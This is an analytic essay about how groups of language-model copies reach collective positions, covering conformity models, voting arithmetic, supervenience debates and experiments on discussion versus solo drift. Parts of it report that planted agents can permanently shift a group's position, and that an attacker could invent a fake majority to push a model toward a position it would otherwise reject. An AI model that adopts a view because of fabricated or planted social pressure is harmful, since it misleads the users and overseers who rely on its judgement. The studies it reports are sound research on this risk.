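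So here too, a measurement from one situation may not apply in another. Someone who measured β in a group of ten would overestimate how well most of these models agree in a group of a thousand. The number of other agents had a different effect in the sharing experiment, where agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share. But the remaining contacts in that experiment were silent, while here every agent that doesn't support one label supports the other.

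The ten models date from 2023 and 2024 and range from Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), used nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The models that can reason at length before answering ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they may not respond as they would in normal use.

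### One response curve, two outcomes

The follow-up study replaced the meaningless labels with 100 pairs of options, most of them political or social positions. Since models favor some positions over others, the formula needs a bias, h:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

With this curve, the same agents can end up on either side. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks A 69 per cent of the time. A large group that starts with more than about 29 per cent support for A settles at about 99 per cent. If it starts with less, it settles at about 6 per cent, despite the bias towards A. With β at 2, both outcomes are possible only if h is between about −0.27 and 0.27.

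In the experiments, groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When nine in ten agents started with biological classification, virtually every group stayed with it. When seven in ten did, some groups settled on biological classification and others on self-identification. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always ended up favoring renewable energy. The researchers estimated that a group could get stuck on the option its agents lean against for more than 60 per cent of the pairs of options with the largest Gemma model, about 60 per cent with Gemini and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

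A temporary influence can therefore have a permanent effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological classification to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents adopted that position and kept it after the 35 had left. They describe this as collective memory, since no individual agent remembers anything. The past is preserved in the list of current opinions, which the program shows to each agent in turn.

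The paper calls a group "misaligned" when it settles on the side its agents lean against. The term doesn't imply that the group's position is wrong. For example, one of the other pairs in the paper is cats and dogs.

Two groups with the same weights, prompt and response curve can hold opposite positions because they started with different opinions. This is a problem for the claim that the result was already in the single model. The curve shows that both outcomes are possible, but predicting which one a group will reach also requires knowing its starting opinions, and near the tipping point even those give only a probability.

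### List and Pettit on supervenience

Philosophers were discussing how a group's judgments depend on its members well before anyone built groups of language-model agents. A group's judgments *supervene* on its members' contributions if the judgments can't differ unless the contributions do. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit accept that group judgments supervene in this way and see nothing mysterious in group agency. But they argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition can't generally depend only on what the members think about that proposition, which would be "proposition-wise" supervenience. It has to depend on the members' whole sets of judgments, which they call "set-wise" supervenience.

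In the original case of the three judges, only Judge 1 thinks the defendant is liable, but voting on the premises yields "liable". Now suppose that Judges 2 and 3 both think there was neither a contract nor a breach. The judges' opinions on liability are the same as before, but the court now rejects both premises by two votes to one and finds the defendant not liable. Given the voting procedure, the judges' opinions on all the questions therefore determine the verdict, but their opinions on liability alone do not.

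If the copies agree about everything, the distinction makes no practical difference, because one copy's answer on liability is also the court's. It matters when the copies disagree in the way the judges do, either by chance or because each has read a different part of the file. Someone who asks each copy only about liability may then predict the wrong verdict.

When copies interact, even their whole sets of opinions may not determine the group's result. In the naming games with "her" and "his", two models gave almost the same first answers, but their groups settled on different words because their agents responded differently to one another. List and Pettit's argument concerns how a group combines judgments that its members have already formed. It would extend to discussions only if the members' contributions included their response curves as well as their first opinions.

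### Sylvan's reply

List and Pettit drew stronger conclusions in their later book *Group Agency*. According to Sylvan, they argue that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that group agents depend on their members so holistically that one can't predict what a group agent will think from facts about its members. Sylvan rejects both conclusions in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012). A redundant realist accepts that group agents exist but thinks that facts about them reduce to facts about individuals.

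List and Pettit rely partly on the fact that a group must often believe things that few of its members personally believe. Sylvan replies that the group's belief may still consist in weaker attitudes that the members hold to the same proposition. For example, Judges 2 and 3 don't believe that the defendant is liable, but they may be willing to let "liable" stand as the court's view. If the court's belief consists in this willingness, it reduces to the judges' attitudes.

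List and Pettit also rely on the claim that a group's belief in one proposition often depends on its members' attitudes to other propositions. Sylvan calls this claim ambiguous and argues that the only true reading has no bearing on whether group beliefs reduce. The ambiguity may be that "depends on" can describe either what leads to a belief or what the belief consists in. The votes on the contract and the breach lead to the verdict, but the court's belief might still consist in the judges' acceptance of that verdict.

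Sylvan holds that List and Pettit's claim about prediction is either false or uncontroversial. The court example fits this view. Everyone would accept that the verdict can't be predicted from the judges' opinions on liability alone, but it can be predicted from their opinions on every question together with the procedure.

The experiments with copies mostly support Sylvan's view on prediction. An agent's first answers don't reliably predict what its group will do, but a sufficiently complete response curve does when combined with the starting conditions and the network. The weaker attitudes Sylvan describes are also easy to find in a naming game, where agents go along with a word they have no preference for.

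But the copies in some groups may lack these attitudes. Suppose a developer asks three copies about the reasons for a decision, as in Pettit's pay-raise case, and a program derives the conclusion from their votes. Each copy opposes the conclusion. None of them knows about the procedure or sees the result, so it is hard to say that they are willing to let it stand. If the group still believes the conclusion, its belief can't consist in the copies' weaker attitudes towards it. Sylvan could reply that this group has no belief, only a program that produces an output. List and Pettit could say that the copies' judgments on the reasons still determine the result set-wise. Both replies are compatible with perfect prediction of the result, so experiments on predictability can't settle whether group attitudes reduce to those of the members.

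### Predicting a result and holding it

The fourth view claims both that one can calculate the group's result from a member's response curve and that the member holds the resulting attitude. These claims are easy to confuse.

A group's result can be predictable from how one member responds to others, even if that member wouldn't produce it alone. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the naming-game studies, remarks in a press release from City St George's, University of London, that one can't understand a traffic jam by studying one car. But if we know how a driver brakes when the car ahead slows down, we can calculate when a jam will form on a busy road, even though a driver alone on the road isn't in one.

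The same point applies to the Gemma agents' opinions. An agent chooses self-identification when the others are evenly split and tends to choose biological classification when nearly all of them support it. If an agent latently held every answer it was disposed to give in some situation, it would latently hold both positions. By that standard, a model would latently hold any opinion that some prompt could elicit.

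A defender of the view could say that the agent has a single conditional attitude, which is to support self-identification unless a large majority disagrees. That seems a fair description of the agent, but the group's position is support for biological classification, which an agent with only the conditional attitude has not yet adopted. The agent does adopt that position once it has seen the list and joined the majority, but by then its context has changed.

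In other cases, it is more reasonable to say that the single model already had the result. When the village leaders in the evacuation task pool their facts and choose North Hill, they reach the conclusion that a copy with all the facts usually reaches alone. The discussion gives each copy evidence it lacked. A Gemma agent that joins a majority, by contrast, has learned only what the others support. Both results may be predictable, but the model would reach only the first by weighing the evidence itself.

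A failure to predict the result also does not show that the group has an attitude of its own. If two words are equally attractive, chance may decide which one a group adopts, so nobody could have predicted the choice. But every member may still end up using the same word as the group.

### Testing one copy at a time

In an interview with Dolan, published as *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo said that "a single measured number is enough" to predict how a group of a given model will behave. De Marzo also said that testing models individually reveals little about how a population of them will act. These statements are compatible because the number comes from showing an agent what the others support, which ordinary tests don't do. According to City St George's, safety evaluations almost always test one agent on its own, and the few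 that test groups use a single group size.

A developer could therefore learn a lot by testing one copy in the situations it would meet in a group. For instance, the developer could invent colleagues for the copy, tell it that 10, 50 or 90 per cent of them support a harmful plan, and vary how many there are. De Marzo and colleagues warn that an attacker could likewise invent a majority to get a model to take a position it would otherwise reject.

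This works only when there are few situations to cover. In the sharing experiment, the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, even though the prompt includes only two numbers about the other agents. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues built, an agent's response could depend on the wording of every email it had received, and no one could measure it for all possible emails. A developer can sample some of these situations, but has to run the whole team to find out which ones the agents create for one another.

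## Whether copies given the same input disagree

Copies with different roles or files can clearly disagree, but it is less clear that copies with the same instructions and evidence do. If these copies never disagree, a vote among them normally just returns the view they share.

### Machines that stay identical

Copies of a program that start in the same state and receive the same input can't disagree if the program leaves nothing to chance. Computer scientists established this long before anyone built groups of language-model agents. In 1980 Dana Angluin studied networks of identical processors that have no names and all run the same program. Suppose the processors form a ring and have to choose one of themselves as leader. They all start in the same state. In each round, every processor sends messages to its neighbors, reads the messages it receives and updates its state. Processors in the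 same state send the same messages, so they also receive the same messages. If the program leaves nothing to chance, they all finish the round in the same state. This is true of every later round too, so if one processor ever declares itself leader, they all do. *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique*, a paper on how processors can choose values that differ from one another's, attributes the difficulty to symmetry, because two processors with exactly the same view of their surroundings can't come to differ by following fixed rules.

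The argument also applies to copies of a language model that have identical contexts, generate text without randomness, and all respond at the same time. Discussion may change their views, but every copy's views change in the same way, so a vote at any point is unanimous.

The argument fails if there are even small asymmetries. In a star-shaped network, the processor at the center has different connections from the others and can become the leader. If copies of a model speak in turn, the second has the first's message in its context, so their inputs differ. Copies given the same instructions can therefore have different inputs, and in many groups the inputs are the same only for the first answers.

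### Two copies and eight targets

Real copies can come close to this extreme. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running on the same model ten steps to collect eight targets, such as colored balls on a table. At each step, both agents chose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. In one version of the task, an agent got its target only if the other agent chose a different one. In another, they got a target only if they both chose it.

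The agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba. Their prompt told them to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work, then take the part that fits their own label. Yuan and colleagues kept these instructions fixed and changed only the labels. When the agents had to choose different targets, they collected all eight in time in this share of attempts:

| What tells the agents apart | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
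|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

When the agents had to choose the same target, they succeeded every time in all nine conditions.

At temperature zero, the agents without labels still collected something in about a fifth of the steps, so they can't have been identical. A likely cause is the rounding differences that make servers slightly unpredictable at temperature zero.

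A label helps only if the agents use it in their reasoning. With an ordinary prompt at temperature zero, pairs of agents labelled "Leader" and "Follower" never finished the table task. Neither label says which balls belong to whom, so both agents picked the same obvious ball, collided, and then revised their choices in the same way. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped somewhat, but an agent that tries to predict its copy tends to repeat its own reasoning. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to choose differently.

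Chance can separate copies, but there is a limit to how reliably it can do so. If both agents draw independently from the same distribution, and p_k is the probability of choosing target k, they choose different targets with probability

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²).

The sum of squares is smallest, at 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, when all eight targets are equally likely. The agents therefore choose different targets with probability at most 7/8, whatever the model, prompt or temperature. To clear the table in the minimum of four steps, they must choose different targets four times in a row, with eight, six, four and two balls left. The probability of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent.

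This limit doesn't explain why the copies did so badly. Ten steps allow six collisions, and two agents that picked at random from the remaining balls would finish in time about 98 per cent of the time. The copies without labels finished only 11 per cent of the time at temperature 1, so they must have kept picking from the same few balls even with more randomness in their choices. The instruction to look for a division of labor that both agents would arrive at may have made their choices more alike.

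A trivial difference in the input had a much larger effect than a difference in the model. With labels, an ordinary prompt and temperature 0.7, pairs that had to choose different targets succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Replacing one agent with a different model, Gemma-4-26B, raised this to 53 per cent. Keeping both agents on the same model but showing one of them the target list in reverse order raised it to 95 per cent. The reversed list also reduced their success at choosing the same target from 97 per cent to zero. Each agent probably still preferred whatever came first on its list.

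### Repeated and reworded questions

Picking a ball is a matter of coordination rather than belief or value. The simplest way to test whether copies differ in belief or value is to ask a model the same question again with an empty context, which amounts to asking another copy.

Some models nearly always repeat their moral judgments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were sent again days or weeks later, Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8 per cent, but a third model, Luna, only 85.6 per cent.

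*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged every dilemma three times at temperature 0.4, deciding whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. GPT-4.1's three verdicts differed in about 4 per cent of the dilemmas and DeepSeek V3's in about 13 per cent.

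Minor edits to a dilemma, such as altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about as many as repeating the dilemma unedited. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24 per cent. Even when the story stayed the same, about 23 per cent of the verdicts changed if the model had to explain itself before giving its verdict, or if the instructions moved from the user's message to the system prompt. Two copies given the same facts can therefore reach different verdicts because their prompts are laid out differently.

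Some dilemmas produced more variation than others. When a model gave mixed verdicts on a dilemma after being asked repeatedly, its verdict was also most likely to change after an edit. Verdicts that blamed neither party were especially unstable, while verdicts that blamed the other party rarely changed. An average agreement rate of 95 per cent can therefore result from many questions on which copies never disagree and a few on which they split almost evenly.

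Newer models show a similar mixture. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about patients whose habits may have contributed to their illness. Seven of the models were tested both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations, and each configuration answered ten times at temperature 1. The typical configuration gave its most common rating 63 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Some of this disagreement is mild, because the scales had five or seven points and "agree" counted as a different answer from "strongly agree". The models also answered a series of questions in one conversation, so their contexts could differ after the first answer. When asked who should receive a scarce kidney, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose to decide at random in every trial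 of a follow-up test, even when the researchers changed the wording of that option, so copies of either model would have agreed with each other.

Copies also vary when they play a role. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions as if they were particular people, ten times for each person, at temperature 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

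On questions of fact, too, rewording a question affects the answers more than repeating it does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared the two at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 per cent of the time when the wording changed but the meaning did not. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. At temperature zero, answers to the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases. These figures may understate how often copies disagree, because two different wrong answers count as a match.

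An earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), gave models each multiple-choice question in six wordings. On average, 15 to 30 per cent of the questions received at least two different answers.

Copies given the same input do disagree, but with many current models this is rare on most questions. Disagreement is common on questions where the model gives substantial probability to more than one answer, and small differences between prompts make it more common.

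### Shared errors and chance errors

When copies make mistakes, they may all make the same one, or each may make a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when a model answers the same question again, and variance is the part that changes. All the members of a group of copies therefore share the same bias.

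Hägele and colleagues found that variance makes up a larger share of the error when models reason for longer or take more actions. Even on a single question, longer attempts varied more than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a safety question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. Copies that work through a hard problem separately may therefore disagree more than copies that answer a simple question. However, some of the variance on the multiple-choice tests came from the prompts, because the researchers changed the worked examples between samples.

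Averaging the answers of n independent copies divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. If bias accounts for 80 per cent of a model's squared error, averaging any number of copies can remove at most the other 20 per cent.

This may explain a result in *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, AAMAS 2026). The paper had three older models estimate the weight of people and small objects from photographs. For each picture, every model made 15 guesses at each of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1. The median of these guesses was not significantly more accurate than the model's answer at temperature zero. Combining different models did help. In tests that also included product prices, the median of three models' answers at temperature zero beat 68 per cent of individual guesses on average. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so their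 errors partly canceled out. Copies of one model tend to err in the same direction, even at higher temperatures.

The study covers only numerical estimates from images, and it measures accuracy, not how much the answers differ. Variation among answers can split a vote even if it doesn't make the crowd more accurate.

### Three premises and a vote

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much voting can change the outcome when copies vary in this way. Suppose a conclusion requires three premises. Each copy accepts each premise with probability 0.7, independently of its other answers and of the other copies, and accepts the conclusion only if it accepts all three premises. A lone copy then accepts the conclusion with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

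If three copies vote on each premise, a premise passes when at least two accept it. The probability of that is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

All three premises pass with probability 0.784³, or 48 per cent. With eleven copies, each premise passes about 92 per cent of the time, and all three pass 78 per cent of the time. The results change if the copies vote on the conclusion instead:

| | Three copies | Eleven copies |
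|---|---|---|
| Group accepts the conclusion, voting on the premises | 48% | 78% |
| Group accepts the conclusion, voting on the conclusion | 27% | 14% |
| Premise vote accepts what most members reject | 21% | 65% |
| Premise vote accepts what every member rejects | 2% | under 1% |

The last row shows strict divergence. With three copies, this requires the pattern of the pay-raise case, where each member rejects one premise and no two reject the same one. The rejected premises can be assigned to the copies in six ways, so the probability is 6 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3³, or 1.9 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one copy that accepts every premise, so strict divergence becomes rarer as the group grows, even as divergence from most members becomes common.

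These copies have no roles or private information, do not talk to each other, and each have the same 70 per cent chance of accepting any given premise. Yet a lone copy usually rejects the conclusion, while a group of eleven that votes on each premise usually accepts it. The view that chance only adds noise around an answer the copies share is therefore true of each premise here, but not of a conclusion that the group derives from several premises.

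The effect depends on the copies answering independently. Suppose instead that, for each premise, there is a fixed probability that all the copies give the same answer, and that otherwise they answer independently. The shared answer is "yes" 70 per cent of the time, so a lone copy still accepts the conclusion 34 per cent of the time. If the probability of a shared answer is one half, the premise vote accepts the conclusion 41 per cent of the time with three copies and 53 per cent with eleven, and strict divergence occurs in about 0.2 per cent of trios. If the probability is nine tenths, the premise vote accepts the conclusion 36 per cent of the time with three copies and 38 per cent with eleven, and strict divergence occurs in roughly one trio in 50,000. If the answers are always shared, the group accepts the conclusion only when every copy does.

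A model that accepts 70 per cent of the premises it is given might still always give the same answer to the same premise, in which case its copies would never disagree. The calculation applies in full only if the model's answers can vary on each of the three premises in the case at hand. The moral dilemmas suggest that such cases exist but are a minority.

Luna's answers give a more realistic figure. If Luna were equally uncertain about every yes-or-no question, its 85.6 per cent rate of agreement with itself would mean that it gave its usual answer about 92 per cent of the time. If it accepted each of three premises with that probability, a lone copy would accept the conclusion 78 per cent of the time, and a trio voting on the premises would accept it 95 per cent of the time. Strict divergence would occur in about one trio in 500. The group would mostly give the lone model's usual answer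 more reliably.

Connections between one copy's answers also matter. A copy that has accepted one premise may be more inclined to accept the next. In the extreme case, each copy accepts either all three premises or none. A majority for each premise is then also a majority for the conclusion, so the two ways of voting always agree.

Voting only on the conclusion removes the divergence, however correlated the copies' answers are, because the group then accepts the conclusion only if most of its members do. A majority vote still gives "no", a single copy's usual answer here, more consistently than a single copy does.

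## How much of a group's shift comes from discussion and how much from the model alone

Copies of a model often change their answers to a question when they discuss it. They may have influenced one another, but a copy working alone may also change its answer if it keeps writing about the question, because everything it writes becomes part of its context.

Suppose copies of a model rate how acceptable an action is on a scale from 1 to 7. Their first ratings average 3, and after six rounds of discussion they average 4.5. If a lone copy that reconsiders its answer six times ends at 4, then two thirds of the group's change would have happened without discussion. If the lone copy instead drifts down to 2, discussion made a difference of 2.5 points, which is more than the group's rise of 1.5. A study that compares the group only with a single first answer can't distinguish these cases, so it may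 overestimate or underestimate the effect of discussion.

A fair control gives lone copies the same instructions, the same number of rounds and their own earlier text, but no messages from others. If the group decides by majority, the control should also use a vote among lone copies, because voting alone makes a model's usual answer more frequent. Shen and colleagues met part of this standard in their study of AI organizations by giving the lone copy extra rounds or having it simulate a discussion. Many studies, however, compare a long conversation with a single reply.

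### Moral dilemmas in pairs and threes

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion makes language models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. The study used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each group consisted of two or three copies of one model, with no roles and only names such as "Agent_1" to tell them apart.

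The main dilemmas came from psychology. In the *personal* ones, someone harms a person directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. In the *impersonal* ones, the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. The agents rated how acceptable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Agents in groups discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus and to change their minds if the arguments warranted it. Each agent then gave a final rating in private.

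On personal dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for group members as for lone copies. If a lone copy rated an action above 4 in 20 per cent of cases, a group member would do so in about 31 per cent. Pairs and trios did not differ significantly from each other. Across models, the odds ratio ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where only trios showed a significant effect, to 5.2 for Gemma 3. Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. In a separate set of dilemmas about harmful actions, groups of Qwen3 and QwQ were more accepting of the actions than lone copies, but groups of Qwen2.5 were less accepting.

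Human groups also tend to become more utilitarian, and one study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. They conclude that the cause differs between language models, with some groups giving less weight to moral rules and others becoming more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Taken at face value, their own estimates don't fit the second explanation well. Agreement with impartial principles fell significantly in three models and didn't change significantly in the others, while willingness to cause harm rose in five of the six. The wording of the arguments didn't explain the shift either. Group members' arguments sounded less negative (a classifier labelled 19 per cent of them as disgust, compared with 39 per cent for lone copies), but the calmer tone could be a result of the higher ratings.

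The lone copies had less time to reflect than the group members. Each lone copy wrote one argument and gave one rating, while each group member wrote six contributions and then a private reflection. The experiment therefore shows that groups move away from the lone model's first answer, but a lone model might reach the same position if it wrote as much.

A sample discussion in the paper suggests that both discussion and the model alone may contribute to the shift. Two copies consider a parent who must hand over one of two children to a doctor for lethal experiments, or lose both. Their twelve ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Early on, the first copy raises its rating from 2 to 4, citing the second copy's point that the parent has no free choice. Later, the second copy moves from 5 to 6 although the first has just defended 5. In its private reflection, the first copy goes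 up to 7, although its partner's last message repeats the one before it almost word for word. A lone copy rereading its own reasoning might have taken these later steps too.

### The same agents alone and together

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) included a solo condition, the control that the moral dilemma experiments lacked. Groups of 25 agents, all running on the same model, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country for ten rounds. Each agent was given a persona with a job, such as nurse or shop owner, and a starting opinion, with equal numbers of agents on each side. In the solo condition, the same agents began with the same first messages, but after that each saw only its own previous message. A separate model rated the stance of every message on a scale from −1 to +1.

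The researchers measured the spread of opinion by its variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. They ran 36 sets of agents alone and in three kinds of network, which gave 108 comparisons:

| Condition | Spread in round 1 | Spread in round 10 | Average loss | Average distance from neutral in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% | 0.60 |
| Each agent reads about six others | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% | 0.74 |
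| Two loosely connected communities | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% | 0.77 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% | 0.81 |

In 98 of the 108 comparisons, the group ended with less spread than the same agents working alone. But the lone agents' spread also fell, by an average of 0.25, compared with 0.46 for the groups. If the same drift happens inside groups, it accounts for a little over half of their loss. Without the solo condition, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of discussion.

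Nearly all of the solo loss happened between the first and second rounds. Part of it may come from the instructions, since only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. The groups had the same change in instructions, so the comparison is still valid.

Discussion also changed the direction in which the agents moved. They started at an average distance of 0.70 from neutral and became more moderate alone but more extreme in groups. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of these all 25 agents held the same extreme position. Since the starting opinions were balanced, agents that only averaged what they read would have ended near the middle.

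The group's opinion may differ less from that of the model without a persona than from the opinions assigned to its members. Fadel and colleagues did not test whether the model itself favors the winning side. If it does, the discussions may have moved the agents from their assigned opinions back to the model's own, and then to a more extreme version of it.

The experiment used small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with seven or eight billion parameters. The agents were not identical, and 13 of the 25 had an instruction saying they were prone to confirmation bias. The 108 comparisons are not independent, because each solo run served as the control for three groups.

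The way agents receive one another's messages seems to affect how much discussion makes them converge. In one attempt to slow the convergence, researchers removed names from the messages, sorted the arguments by side and asked each agent for its view twice, with the sides in opposite orders. An agent's stance changed only if both answers moved in the same direction. Agents that had stopped changing their minds also had to answer an argument for the other side. Together, these changes doubled the final spread, from 0.113 to 0.226, and reduced the number of one-sided endings from 53 to 5. The spread was still smaller than for agents working alone.

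Copies of larger models also converge. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave copies of models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro different personas and had them review code, job applications and scientific papers. Over successive rounds, the copies' scores became more alike and moved towards the ends of the scale. Comparing rounds doesn't show how much of this change came from discussion, because the scores might have drifted without it. The researchers found stronger evidence of influence when they instructed one agent to favor stereotypical hiring decisions. The other agents' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed that agent.

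### The pull of the model's own opinion

If copies receive opposite opinions to defend, they may converge because they persuade each other or because each returns to what the model would say anyway. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these effects statistically. Pairs of copies discussed twelve statements, on subjects from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, for five rounds. Each copy started with an assigned opinion between −2 and +2. In simplified form, the equation for how much an agent's opinion x changes in one round is

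change in x = α(y − x) + β(b − x).

Here y is the other agent's opinion, b is the opinion the model tends towards on this topic, α is how strongly the agents influence each other, and β is how strongly the model is pulled towards b. The full equation lets these effects fade over time. It also includes a tendency to agree with any statement and the second speaker's tendency to stay close to the first speaker's opening opinion.

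For example, let α be 0.2, β be 0.4 and b be 1, and start the agents at −2 and +2. After one round of discussion, they are at 0 and 0.8. If they had worked alone, with α at zero, they would be at −0.8 and 1.6. Discussion has brought them much closer together, but their average is 0.4 in both cases. The agents shift each other by equal amounts in opposite directions, so only the model's own pull can move the average. The agents eventually settle at 1 with or without discussion.

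For most of the six models, the pull towards the model's own opinion was the largest effect, followed by the influence of the other agent. The agents moved towards an opinion that largely matched the one the model gave when asked alone. When Brockers and colleagues trained versions of one model, Mixtral, on messages expressing different opinions about climate change, the opinion on which the agents converged shifted accordingly. Unlike the other models' agents, Grok 4.1's stayed about as far apart as they began.

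The equation assumes that influence is proportional to disagreement, so two agents with the same opinion can't push each other to a more extreme one. But the groups that Fadel and colleagues studied became more extreme, while the same agents alone became more moderate. In naming games, groups can also develop a preference that single agents lack. The equation may therefore describe pairs of agents with opposite opinions well but miss what happens in larger groups.

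*The Deliberative Illusion* also found that groups tend to return to the model's own view. Each group ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5, and each agent was given some of the facts about a moral dispute or news story and a "yes" or "no" position to defend. After three rounds, the group's majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could read whose messages.

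These figures show only a moderate pull, since two unrelated answers to a yes-or-no question would match half the time if "yes" and "no" were equally common. But some of the mismatches probably come from chance. A model that gives its usual answer 85 per cent of the time gives the same answer on two attempts only about 75 per cent of the time.

Discussion had a clearer effect on which facts the agents mentioned. The researchers tracked facts that could change how someone judges an issue. By the last round, between about a fifth and three quarters of them no longer appeared in any agent's message. For GPT-4.1 on news stories, most of the loss came from discussion, since 68 per cent of the facts disappeared when every agent read every other agent's messages, but only 19 per cent did when the agents went through the same number of rounds without interacting.

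Losing facts and reaching agreement are partly separate effects. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly changed how many facts survived. The loss may still affect the group's conclusions. The researchers tested groups on less controversial disputes, choosing only ones that the lone model had judged correctly with the full story. The groups were wrong 19 per cent of the time, but they could not have done better than the lone model on these cases, so the result doesn't show that discussion reduces accuracy overall.

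### Conversations without a topic

Copies also become repetitive when nobody gives them opinions to defend. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk with no task or topic. They ran the main conversations for 1,000 rounds, with models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They also ran 200-round conversations to test whether changes to the setup made a difference.

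To track the content, the researchers used a program that converts passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. They measured how far each ten-round stretch was from the first. The conversations moved away from their starting point early and then largely stopped moving, even though new words kept appearing. Reddit discussions moved further from their starting points than model-written continuations on the same topics did.

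In the solo control, a single copy wrote for 200 rounds with the same memory system but nobody to talk to. Its text followed the same pattern of early movement and later slowing, so the slowing doesn't require a group. Compared with groups of three, the lone copy stayed further from its starting point with one model and closer to it with the other three, but none of these differences was statistically significant. There were only three runs for each model and group size, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of discussion. The groups did use a wider vocabulary than the lone copy.

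Conversations also remained about as narrow after Kong and colleagues altered a Llama model's internal activity in a way that cut its tendency to go along with others by 58 per cent.

It is less clear whether the groups ended in the same place as the lone copies. The main measure is how far a conversation has moved, and two conversations can move equally far in different directions. Separate runs of the same model sometimes settled on different, though related, subjects, so the weights alone don't determine where a conversation ends up. The study also measured what the copies wrote about, and copies can keep returning to a subject without agreeing about it.

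### An experiment with identical copies

In studies with a solo control, discussion usually adds to the shift, but by less than a comparison with first answers suggests. Discussion made agents with different personas more alike than they became alone and pushed them towards one side. It also made agents drop facts that they would otherwise have kept. In conversations without a topic, it had no clear effect on how far the content moved. There is weaker evidence that discussion takes identical copies to a moral or political position that a lone copy wouldn't reach. The moral dilemmas were tested on nearly identical copies, but without an extended solo control. The political discussions had that control, but the agents were given personas.

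An experiment could combine the two by using the moral dilemmas, with no personas or assigned opinions, and giving every copy the same prompt. Some copies would discuss a dilemma in groups of three for six rounds, while others would spend six rounds alone, rereading their own arguments and rating the action again each time. The prompt should not include an instruction to reach a consensus, since that alone could change the ratings. Three copies also write about three times as much as one, so some of the lone copies should continue until each has written as much as a whole group.

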